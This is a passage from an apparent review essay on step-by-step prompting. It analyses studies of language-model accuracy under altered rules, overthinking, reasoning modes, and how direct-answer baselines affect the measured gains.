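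The guitar results also suggest that common rules are easier. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop D", which guitarists often use and which lowers one string from E to D. Among the others, accuracy tended to fall as the strings moved further from their usual notes. This pattern is less clear on the ukulele, where GPT-4 with the prompt did worst when only one string had moved, by a single note from G to F.

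The gain from the prompt doesn't follow the same pattern as accuracy. GPT-4 gained most in the two rare bases and lost 22 points in base 8, one of the common ones. On the guitar, the gain was 3.3 points for drop D and 8.3 points for the tuning furthest from standard. If written steps are real computation with a bias toward the familiar, one might expect the prompt to help more under the more common altered rules. More accurate direct answers leave less to gain, which may explain part of the difference, but not the loss in base 8.

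In the spatial task, the prompt does help more under the common rule. GPT-4 improved most when north and south were swapped, a convention that Wu and colleagues note some plotting programs use. In their default, north points toward smaller y values, as in most image software. Swapping north and south makes y increase upward, as in school graphs, so it is debatable which version is the altered rule. With the prompt, PaLM-2 also scored higher on the swapped version (95%) than on the default (84%).

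Wu and colleagues also studied closeness without altering anything, using the full logic dataset of 1,204 problems. They asked each model which premises it believed, then fitted a logistic regression to predict when it would answer correctly. The models did better when they believed more of the premises and when the correct answer agreed with their beliefs about the conclusion, two effects that would be absent if they worked only from the premises.

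Longer numbers made the rule gap wider. GPT-4's accuracy with the step-by-step prompt was as follows.

| Digits per number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Wu and colleagues see the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, since a stored answer doesn't become harder to recall when the sum is longer. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have stored most of the answers. Accuracy would also decline slowly if GPT-4 used a reliable method of addition. If errors in the columns were independent, doubling the number of columns would roughly square the accuracy, which gives 96% for four digits in base 10 and 15% in base 9. The actual score is almost exactly as predicted in base 9 and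 lower than predicted in base 10.

The results for bases 11 and 16 fit this simple model less well. Squaring the two-digit score in base 16 gives a predicted accuracy of 55%, but GPT-4 scored 9.1%. Something besides independent errors must be lowering accuracy there, perhaps difficulty with digits written as letters. Wu and colleagues did not collect direct answers for the longer sums, so we don't know whether the gain also shrinks with length.

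### Worked examples

Wu and colleagues also added solved examples before the addition problem and kept the step-by-step instruction. Each example shows a sum worked out column by column, with the carry written out. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
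| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example raised accuracy in base 8 by 37 points, so GPT-4 could already add in base 8. The general instruction had either not triggered the right procedure or triggered a worse one. In base 9, sixteen examples raised accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, a much larger gain than the 15.2 points from the instruction alone.

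In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered accuracy by 31 and 25 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that letter digits caused the drops, since these are the only two tested bases that use them. GPT-4 needed four examples to recover in base 11 and eight in base 16.

They conclude that more examples are unlikely to remove the rule gap, because the improvement levels off. Base 9 supports this best, since it gained only 2.6 points between eight and sixteen examples. Base 11 still gained 7.3 points, and in base 8 the gap had disappeared. So for addition, much of the gap that remained with the general prompt came from poor execution that a better prompt could correct.

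### Whether the altered tasks are harder in themselves

The rule gap shows reliance on familiar rules only if both versions of a task are equally hard, and Wu and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee this. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. In the melody task, a model may recall the song in C major and then transpose the note, which means doing the whole default task plus another step.

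They answer that nothing forces a model to use the two-step method. A model that had learned the melody as a pattern of intervals could start it in any key, so having to go through C major is a sign of dependence on the default. This is reasonable, but the method is also normal among musicians, as they acknowledge. Some keys on their list are awkward for anyone. B-sharp major, for example, sounds the same as C major but needs double sharps to write down.

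In two other tasks, the default and altered versions are unequal in ways that matter more. For the logic task, Wu and colleagues chose problems in which GPT-4 believed all the premises and its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore do well on the default version by using common sense and ignoring the premises. In SET, the usual rule lets a player work out the missing card from the other two without looking at the board. Under the altered rule, the missing card could always have either of two numbers, so the player has to check which card is on the board.

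The method a model uses can add further steps. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that models given the general step-by-step prompt tend to convert numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, which requires extra multiplications and divisions. On sums in bases 9, 11 and 16, GPT-3.5 averaged 8.2% with the general prompt and 20.8% with five worked examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a shorter method for base 8, which is to add as if in base 10 and then adjust the result. For 14 + 57, the first step gives 71, and adding 2 for the one carry gives 73, which is still one step more than the default task needs.

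Extra difficulty in an altered task lowers accuracy, so the rule gap overstates how much a model depends on familiar rules. It may also increase the gain, because Kojima and colleagues found that written steps help most with problems that have several steps. This could explain some of the gain in melody and SET, so a larger gain under altered rules is not by itself evidence that the model's reasoning carries over.

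Testing people on the same tasks would help show whether the altered versions are simply harder, since people's accuracy should then fall too. Wu and colleagues did not do this, but they suppose that people might do worse under time pressure and could adapt if they had time to think. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people and GPT models attempted the same letter puzzles, using alphabets with up to 20 letters out of place and comprehension checks modeled on those of Wu and colleagues. The eleven tasks could be tested the same way, though Webb and colleagues caution that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy.

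Some altered tasks may also be too easy. In the logic task, a model could replace an odd word with the ordinary one, solve the familiar problem and then put the odd word back. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why scores on altered logic problems are high. With the prompt, GPT-4 got 82.7% of these problems right, compared with 38.6% of base-9 sums. Under the third explanation, we would expect the reverse, because base-9 addition is short and has ordinary-looking answers, whereas the premises of the altered logic problems contradict common sense.

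### How Wu and colleagues interpret the results

Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompt and worked examples generally improve accuracy but do not close the gap between default and altered rules. They attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that the models learned procedures too closely tied to the default conditions. They see reasoning and reciting as a continuum on which a model can do some of each on the same task, so they do not conclude that the models only recite.

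The paper's main evidence for reasoning is that scores under the two rules tend to rise and fall together. When the prompt for SET showed one card instead of two, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% under the usual rule and from 61% to 6% under the altered one. Chords that were easier for GPT-4 in standard tuning were also easier in other tunings, and models that did well under default rules usually did well under altered ones. Some ability apparently carries over, but it need not be the ability to apply the rule, because searching more card combinations is harder under any rule.

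The spatial task is an exception. With the prompt, GPT-4 had the highest default score of the four models, at 98%, but averaged 25.5% under altered directions. PaLM-2 scored 84% by default and 66% under altered directions. GPT-4 gained the most from the prompt under the default rule and lost the most accuracy when the rule changed.

Later studies with altered program rules have also found large gaps in accuracy between standard and altered rules in stronger models. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models short programs and a formal statement of what each symbol does. In one version, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In another, letters from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the symbols. Accuracy reached 90% under standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under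 altered rules and with more complex programs. Because that drop includes the effect of added complexity, it is an upper limit on the effect of the altered rules alone.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested open models on the same two alterations, with and without written reasoning. Even on the simpler question of how a program ends, the models relied on the usual meanings of symbols and did especially badly under both alterations.

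Performance on chess has improved more. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested several generations of GPT models under the standard rules, on positions that varied in how closely they resembled those in ordinary games. Reasoning improved play in every condition, including the least familiar positions, but GPT-5 with a moderate amount of reasoning still proposed an illegal move in 12.4% of those positions.

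## Why step-by-step answers lose accuracy or slip back to the familiar answer

The step-by-step prompt can lower accuracy on a familiar task, which narrows the gap between familiar-rule and altered-rule accuracy. GPT-4's score on standard ukulele chords, for example, fell by half with the prompt. Under altered rules, the written reasoning can start out correctly and then slip back to the usual rule or the expected answer. This limits the accuracy gain under altered rules and widens the gap.

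### Two explanations of losses on familiar tasks

Wu and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the prompt hurt PaLM-2 on ordinary addition and GPT-4 on standard chords.

The first explanation is overthinking. People seldom say "let's think step by step" about an easy question, so the phrase may lead the model to treat the question as harder than it is. The model then writes a longer solution than it needs, and each extra step can introduce an error.

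The second reason is that the model may have memorized the answers to common problems without learning how to work them out. Chord charts, for example, usually show where the fingers go but not how to find those positions from the notes of the strings. The model can reproduce a memorized chart when it answers directly, but it has to derive the positions when it answers step by step.

The two conjectures lead to different expectations:

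| What to observe | If the model overthinks | If it stored answers but not the method |
|---|---|---|
| The written text | The right answer often appears and then gives way to a wrong one | The steps go wrong before they reach the right answer |
| Single steps, asked on their own | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| Problems that lose most | Easy ones, whether common or rare | Common ones, whether easy or hard |
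| Direct answers under altered rules | Can stay accurate | Mostly wrong, because the stored answers no longer apply |

The ukulele results fit memorization better. With direct answers, GPT-4 did far better in standard tuning than in altered ones. The prompt narrowed this gap by lowering the score in standard tuning and raising it in altered ones. We would expect this if the prompt made GPT-4 replace memorized charts with a poor method that works to some extent in any tuning.

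GPT-4's loss in base 8 fits neither conjecture well, since it had a good method, as its score with one worked example showed, but did not use it. (One could call a needless detour through base 10 a kind of overthinking, but then the term covers almost any bad solution.)

### Leaving a right answer behind

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues read a random selection of answers and found overthinking on the MultiArith word problems. The model tended to continue after reaching the right answer, and the unnecessary steps then changed it to a wrong one. Sometimes it never started reasoning and only rephrased the question. With worked examples in the prompt, the model instead tended to fail when a step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4. Kojima and colleagues give no counts, so we don't know how often these errors occurred.

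Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often five newer models that reason about images and text lose a correct answer after further reasoning. They let each model finish its reasoning, cut the text off at each line break, and made the model answer from every partial version, including an empty one. If some partial version led to the right answer but the complete one did not, they counted the question as harmful overthinking.

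Depending on the model, such questions made up 3.9% to 7.8% of a set of questions about diagrams and 6.6% to 14.2% of MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures. Reasoning could still help a great deal overall. On another set of visual mathematics problems, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% when it had to answer at once and 52.8% after full reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at the first right answer.

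That last figure is an upper limit, because it includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently at each of five stopping points would pick the right option at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the rate was higher on questions without options (24%), where guessing seldom works, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is a fair reply, but questions without options may also call for longer reasoning, which adds stopping points.

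They also sorted 4,842 of these cases by cause. Most involved faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and few involved miscalculation. Shortening the reasoning did not reduce the harm, presumably because a general length limit also cuts off reasoning that would have reached the right answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* studies models that reason without being prompted to, so it is less direct evidence about prompting than a medical test reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026). In that test, step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, a medical language model, by 5.7 points on 4,183 questions. The prompt turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. A modest average loss can therefore result from many changes in both directions.

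In one failure, the model correctly recognized organophosphate poisoning and atropine as its antidote, but kept deliberating and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. This looks like overthinking, but the paper's explanation is closer to memorization, with explicit logic possibly overriding patterns the model absorbed from medical text. Both could be at work on the same test. The paper also reports that 90.7% of the failures were longer than 500 characters. This is weak evidence against long reasoning, because 500 characters is a short paragraph and many successful answers may be as long.

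Errors at individual steps could explain why long solutions fail, without either conjecture. If each step has some chance of error, accuracy can rise with length while the steps are still useful and fall once they are not. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes this account to a different Wu and colleagues, who found this pattern and also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models. The paper instead proposes that the errors come from the limited capacity of the model's attention. On either account, a prompt that always asks for steps should do the most harm where a capable model needs few of them.

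### Tasks that are hard to put into words

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of such losses. It tested models of the time on six kinds of task that psychologists had found people do worse on when they reason in words, adapting one experiment for each kind. In three of the six, step-by-step prompting made most or all of the models do worse.

1. In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. There were 4,400 of these questions, based on 100 grammars, and guessing would get half of them right.
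2. In the face task, the model saw a picture of a face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the people fitted the same verbal description, so a description in words was no help.
3. In the vehicle task, the model learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and receiving corrections, in up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles. The license plate identified every vehicle, so the model could also look up the label it had seen before.

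The table shows percent accuracy for the first two tasks and the average number of passes the model needed for the third. Each cell gives the result for direct answers, then for step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Grammar | Faces | Passes to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
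| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 65.9 → 57.1 | – | – |

The largest drop in accuracy on these three tasks, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On 440 of the grammar questions, GPT-4o answered 94.0% correctly without reasoning, while o1-preview, whose reasoning Liu and colleagues could not turn off, got 57.7%. GPT-4o's 23.1-point drop on the full set is better evidence of the prompt's effect.

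Liu and colleagues argue that the grammar result arises because some patterns are hard to express in language. A direct answer can draw on many small regularities in the strings at once, whereas a written solution has to rely on the few that the model can state. Neither of the conjectures by Wu and colleagues explains the result. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have memorized the answers, because Liu and colleagues sampled the grammars at random. The task is also not easy, so the model did not fail by overcomplicating a simple problem. The memorization conjecture may still be a special case of Liu and colleagues' explanation, because in both the model has a way of answering that it cannot put into words, and the prompt makes it use a worse one.

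The vehicle task is nearer to the second kind of failure. With written reasoning, GPT-4o still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 passes, the same score as applying the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. All the right labels were already in the text it was given. When Liu and colleagues told it to match license plates, it did as well as with direct answers. So GPT-4o could do the task with written reasoning but applied the general rule by default.

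On the other three tasks, the losses that psychologists find in people mostly failed to appear. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other, though it lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini on the same set. It made no significant difference to judgments about tilting cups of water, and it mostly helped with choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. (The main exception was Llama 3.1, whose score on the apartments fell by up to 39 points because it often gave no answer after reasoning.)

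Liu and colleagues looked specifically for tasks where step-by-step answers lose accuracy, so their results don't measure how common such losses are. To check whether their search did better than chance, they drew 100,000 random samples from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. No sample had as large an average loss as Liu and colleagues' six tasks. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the explanation doesn't depend on a particular model.

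### What happens when users switch reasoning on or off

Many newer models have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, used this switch to test models on simple letter operations, such as counting the characters in a word or deciding whether it is a palindrome. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored as follows on 800 palindrome questions.

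| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off, % | Reasoning on, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on the palindrome task only when the prompt contained examples, though Larni and colleagues present the result as a case where reasoning hurts. In the zero-shot condition, which resembles the step-by-step prompt, reasoning helped. With four examples, the model missed 54 more of the 400 real palindromes when reasoning was on, which accounts for almost the whole loss. It rejected non-palindromes almost perfectly with or without reasoning. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning interferes with a task the model can already do. They don't show how, and overthinking alone would not explain why the examples reversed the effect.

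Gemma4-31B, a model of similar size, did about equally well in both modes on the four easiest tasks. Reasoning on easy questions can evidently add unnecessary text without causing errors.

Other studies find that the effect depends on the kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped models with questions about what a speaker really means, where the first, literal reading is usually wrong, but hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics questions where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that on questions about what other people believe, models fail more often when their reasoning is longer. Harder questions could explain both, but limiting the length reduced the failures, so length was probably part of the cause.

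*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, by Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), compares models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were more accurate on four of the six tests, but the ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, scoring 58.4% against 54.1%. That difference is a little over twice its standard error, assuming the roughly 1,400 responses in each group are independent.

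To find out why, Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label what happened in 15,282 pieces of reasoning. On LogiQA2, ordinary models skipped necessary steps more often than reasoning models (34.2% of responses against 20.3%), and the shortcuts often worked. When GPT-4o labeled the reasoning as flawed, ordinary models still reached the right answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models did better, at 40.8% against 17.8% for ordinary models. Long reasoning thus seems to give a model the chance to repair mistakes in a calculation, but less so on questions that reward quick recognition of an argument's form.

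Reasoning models also corrected themselves and expressed doubt much more often. Among the text models, responses that expressed doubt were 13.9 points less accurate than those that did not. This may only mean that hard questions cause doubt. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared several responses to the same question by one reasoning model, the difference disappeared. Self-correction was associated with higher accuracy even among responses to the same question. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the reasoning, which may have influenced some labels.

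In one of their smaller experiments, they told Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a set of mathematics exam questions. A prompt that encouraged well-founded confidence and the right subject knowledge raised the same model's original scores to 90.6% and 62.0%. Each prompt changed several things at once, but the result supports part of the overthinking conjecture, namely that a model can lose accuracy because an instruction makes it hesitate, even when its knowledge hasn't changed.

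Switching modes differs from adding a sentence to a prompt. Larni and colleagues acknowledge that the switch also changes the surrounding template and output length, and that the two modes may reflect different training data. Nyandwi and colleagues compare separately trained models, and the ordinary models often wrote out steps too, because the tests' standard prompts included that instruction. These studies show that more reasoning can lower accuracy, but they do not measure how adding "Let's think step by step" changes accuracy compared with a direct answer.

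### When the reasoning returns to the familiar problem

A model can also understand an unusual condition and begin to reason from it, but end up solving the usual problem. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test for this from 84 competition problems and 80 puzzles.

For the competition problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 220 originals. A stronger model, o4-mini, kept a variant only if it was free of contradictions, had a solution, and had a different answer from the original. A person with mathematical training then reviewed the results, and 84 of the 1,100 variants remained.

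Ten classic puzzles were altered to make their solutions trivial. In the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected that answer as too trivial, treated "permanently" as "temporarily", and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

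Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a condition:

- The model considers one reading of the question after another and drifts away from the plain one.
- It decides that the condition is a typing or translation error. Told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle with disks and pegs, OpenAI's o3 took the word "not" for a slip and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
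- It attends to only part of the instructions, usually the last or most striking part.

To separate these failures from simple misunderstanding, they had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether it showed an understanding of the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy only over the responses that did. Like the comprehension check, this tests whether the model understood the change, but it uses the model's actual response. Each table cell shows this accuracy in percent, first for the ordinary model or mode and then for the reasoning one.

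| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |

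Reasoning lowered accuracy in every comparison, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. The drops were largest in the two Qwen models. On the puzzles, a larger share of responses showed an understanding of the condition with reasoning than without it (96.3% against 84.2% for Qwen3-32B), so misunderstanding can't explain the lower accuracy there.

Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems, using a numerical measure of text similarity. Accuracy held steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent pattern.

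All the models, both ordinary and reasoning, received the instruction "Please reason step by step", so the table compares more written reasoning with less and doesn't measure the gain in accuracy from the prompt. The closest measure of that gain comes from another experiment, in which Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the 34 altered AIME problems and their originals, stopped its reasoning after a set number of tokens, and had it write its solution.

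| Limit on reasoning | Original problems, % correct | Altered problems, % correct | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 28.7 | 51.5 | −22.8 |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0 | 39.7 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.4 | 36.0 | 21.3 |
| None | 72.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 |

Between the shortest and longest reasoning, accuracy rose by 44 points on the familiar problems and fell by 22 points on the altered ones. Longer reasoning was clearly useful, but it was directed at solving the familiar problem even when the question was different. This is hard to reconcile with the view that written reasoning draws out a general ability to follow whatever rules the prompt states.

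Part of the contrast, however, comes from difficulty. The added conditions often make a problem much simpler, so a solution that is long enough for the altered version can be far too short for the original. Wu and colleagues' altered tasks, by contrast, are meant to need the same procedure as the default ones. The answer key may also be imperfect, since o4-mini, which had checked the variants, solved only 19.1% of the altered AIME problems. Treating a strange condition as a mistake is also sometimes reasonable, because real users make typing errors. Base 9 is less likely to look like such an error when a prompt states it as the rule for a whole task.

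Jang and colleagues tested three hints, including one stating that the problem contained no typing errors. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.6% without lowering it on the originals. So some of the failures came from the model treating the question as mistaken, but most remained with the hint.

### Surprising facts

An experiment by He uses policy studies to test for the same pull toward the expected answer in newer models, and compares a plain prompt with a step-by-step one. He classified each of the 40 cases as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. In one counterintuitive case, an Israeli study, parents picked up their children from daycare late more often after the daycare introduced fines. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered every case ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials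 in total.

Fourteen cases needed only a yes or no answer, and the models got 98.7% of these right. The other 26 used a harder format, in which the model had to say whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same if the policy had not been introduced. The gains of 26.7 points on obvious cases and 13.8 on counterintuitive ones come from this harder format alone.

Without written reasoning, accuracy was 70% on the counterintuitive cases, and the totals reported by He imply between 69% and 74% on the obvious ones. The smaller gain on counterintuitive cases therefore isn't explained by less room for improvement. Direct answers showed little or no bias toward the intuitive result. The bias appeared only with written reasoning, which removed most of the errors on obvious cases but less than half of those on counterintuitive ones.

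He also fitted a logistic regression to the results. On obvious cases, the step-by-step prompt multiplied the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by 17.3. On counterintuitive cases, the multiplier was 0.278 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.56), or about 4.8. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive expectation and that later steps only partly overcome it. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the answers without examining the steps. Jang and colleagues did examine the steps, and found that the familiar solution took over gradually.

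One person sorted all the cases, which weakens the result. As a check, three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the outcomes, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.32, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree). Measuring intuitiveness by the share of these people who predicted correctly gave similar results, but with three people this scale is rough.

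The harder format has only eight counterintuitive cases. The errors that remained with the step-by-step prompt are equivalent to missing 1.3 cases every time, so one or two difficult cases could account for nearly all of them. The most likely are the daycare study, with 39% accuracy over all prompts, and a study of gun laws, with 38%. The regression also includes 14 yes-or-no cases, of which 13 are counterintuitive and none is obvious, so the effects of case type and question format are hard to separate in the odds ratio. The percentage-point differences are safer to rely on because they cover only the harder format.

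The prompt also told the model what to consider before answering. Listing the main causes of an outcome may well favor the ones people think of first. A bare "Let's think step by step" might pull the model less toward intuition, or produce a smaller gain.

The wording of the question could also partly explain why the gain is smaller on counterintuitive cases, without any drift in the reasoning. The question describes a world without the policy, so the model has to reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose a model wrongly treats fines as reducing lateness and also fails to reverse the direction. It answers that lateness would have decreased without the fines, which is correct, but only because the two mistakes cancel out. If written reasoning fixes the second mistake but not the first, the answer becomes wrong.

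He's result, even if it holds, concerns surprising facts rather than altered rules. The prompt in that experiment doesn't contain the answer or any premise that implies it, so the model has to recall the study or guess how people behaved. In base-9 addition, the prompt gives the rule and the model only has to calculate. A model could be bad at overcoming intuitions about daycare and still carry correctly in base 9. The direction of the effect may transfer, with written reasoning helping more when it leads toward the usual answer, but there is no reason to expect gains of a similar size.

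The logic task in Wu and colleagues' experiment lies between the two, because its prompt states premises that contradict common sense and asks what follows from them. The step-by-step prompt helped GPT-4 slightly more with these premises than with ordinary ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't show the pattern that He found.

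## How the choice of baseline and scale changes the measured gain

The gain is the step-by-step score minus the direct-answer score, so anything that changes the direct-answer score changes the gain, even if the model reasons exactly as before. Kojima and colleagues ran nearly all of their comparisons twice, changing only the phrase that draws out the final answer. One phrase named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was "The answer is". Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for direct answers, then for the step-by-step prompt.

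| Dataset | Phrase naming the format | Gain, points | Plain phrase | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | +42.1 | 54.3 → 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin flip | 12.8 → 91.4 | +78.6 | 53.8 → 87.8 | +34.0 |
| Date understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 | +18.2 | 33.6 → 61.8 | +28.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | −4.2 | 72.6 → 64.0 | −8.6 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 → 79.3 | +56.6 |
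| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 → 40.5 | +28.0 |

On StrategyQA, changing the phrase shifted the step-by-step score by 2.5 points and the direct score by 41.6. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from the scoring method, in which a program took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply. The lower direct score, 13%, is far below what guessing would give, probably because most of those replies contained neither word.

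The result on the date questions moved the other way, perhaps because the plain phrase left out the instruction to answer with the letter of an option. This choice hardly changed the large arithmetic gains.

### Requested and forced direct answers

A direct answer can also contain unrequested reasoning. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons with a direct answer and found that in 16, nothing stopped the model from working through the problem first. When it does, the baseline already includes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

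To find out how much this matters, they put the same questions to each model in three ways:

- For the step-by-step prompt, they added "Let's think step by step."
- For the requested direct answer, they told the model to give only the final answer, without any working. The reply could still run to 1,024 tokens.
- For the forced direct answer, they wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

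Kojima and colleagues' baseline nearly forced the model to answer without working through the problem first. They wrote the opening phrase of the reply, and the model could then write up to 128 tokens. On arithmetic questions, however, their program kept only the first number, so any working after the opening phrase could not have improved the score.

The main panel in the newer study had 29 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters each. They answered GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Small changes in a prompt's wording and layout can shift accuracy, so Ariel and colleagues averaged each gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They held back a fourth test, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from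 several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished the other analyses. They then repeated the whole experiment with six larger models, which had up to 675 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, answered a smaller set of questions with its reasoning mode off.

### How often models reason unasked

Requested answers ran past the 16 tokens allowed for forced ones on 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH-500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions, averaged across the 29 models. The share varied widely between models, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K, and didn't follow model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions, while the largest Mistral model wrote almost none.

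Long answers don't always contain reasoning. A separate language model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state. It found one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. The share of long answers is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

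The extra text raised accuracy. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model reasons. Essentially every GSM8K answer was long when Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when they forbade working "under any circumstances". Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings they tried, so the forced baseline is much steadier.

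Qwen4-Max shows how far the two baselines can diverge in a strong model. The table covers 100 questions from each test.

| Qwen4-Max | Long requested answers, % | Requested, % correct | Forced, % correct | Step-by-step, % correct | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | +1.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | +3.3 | +15.0 |
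| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

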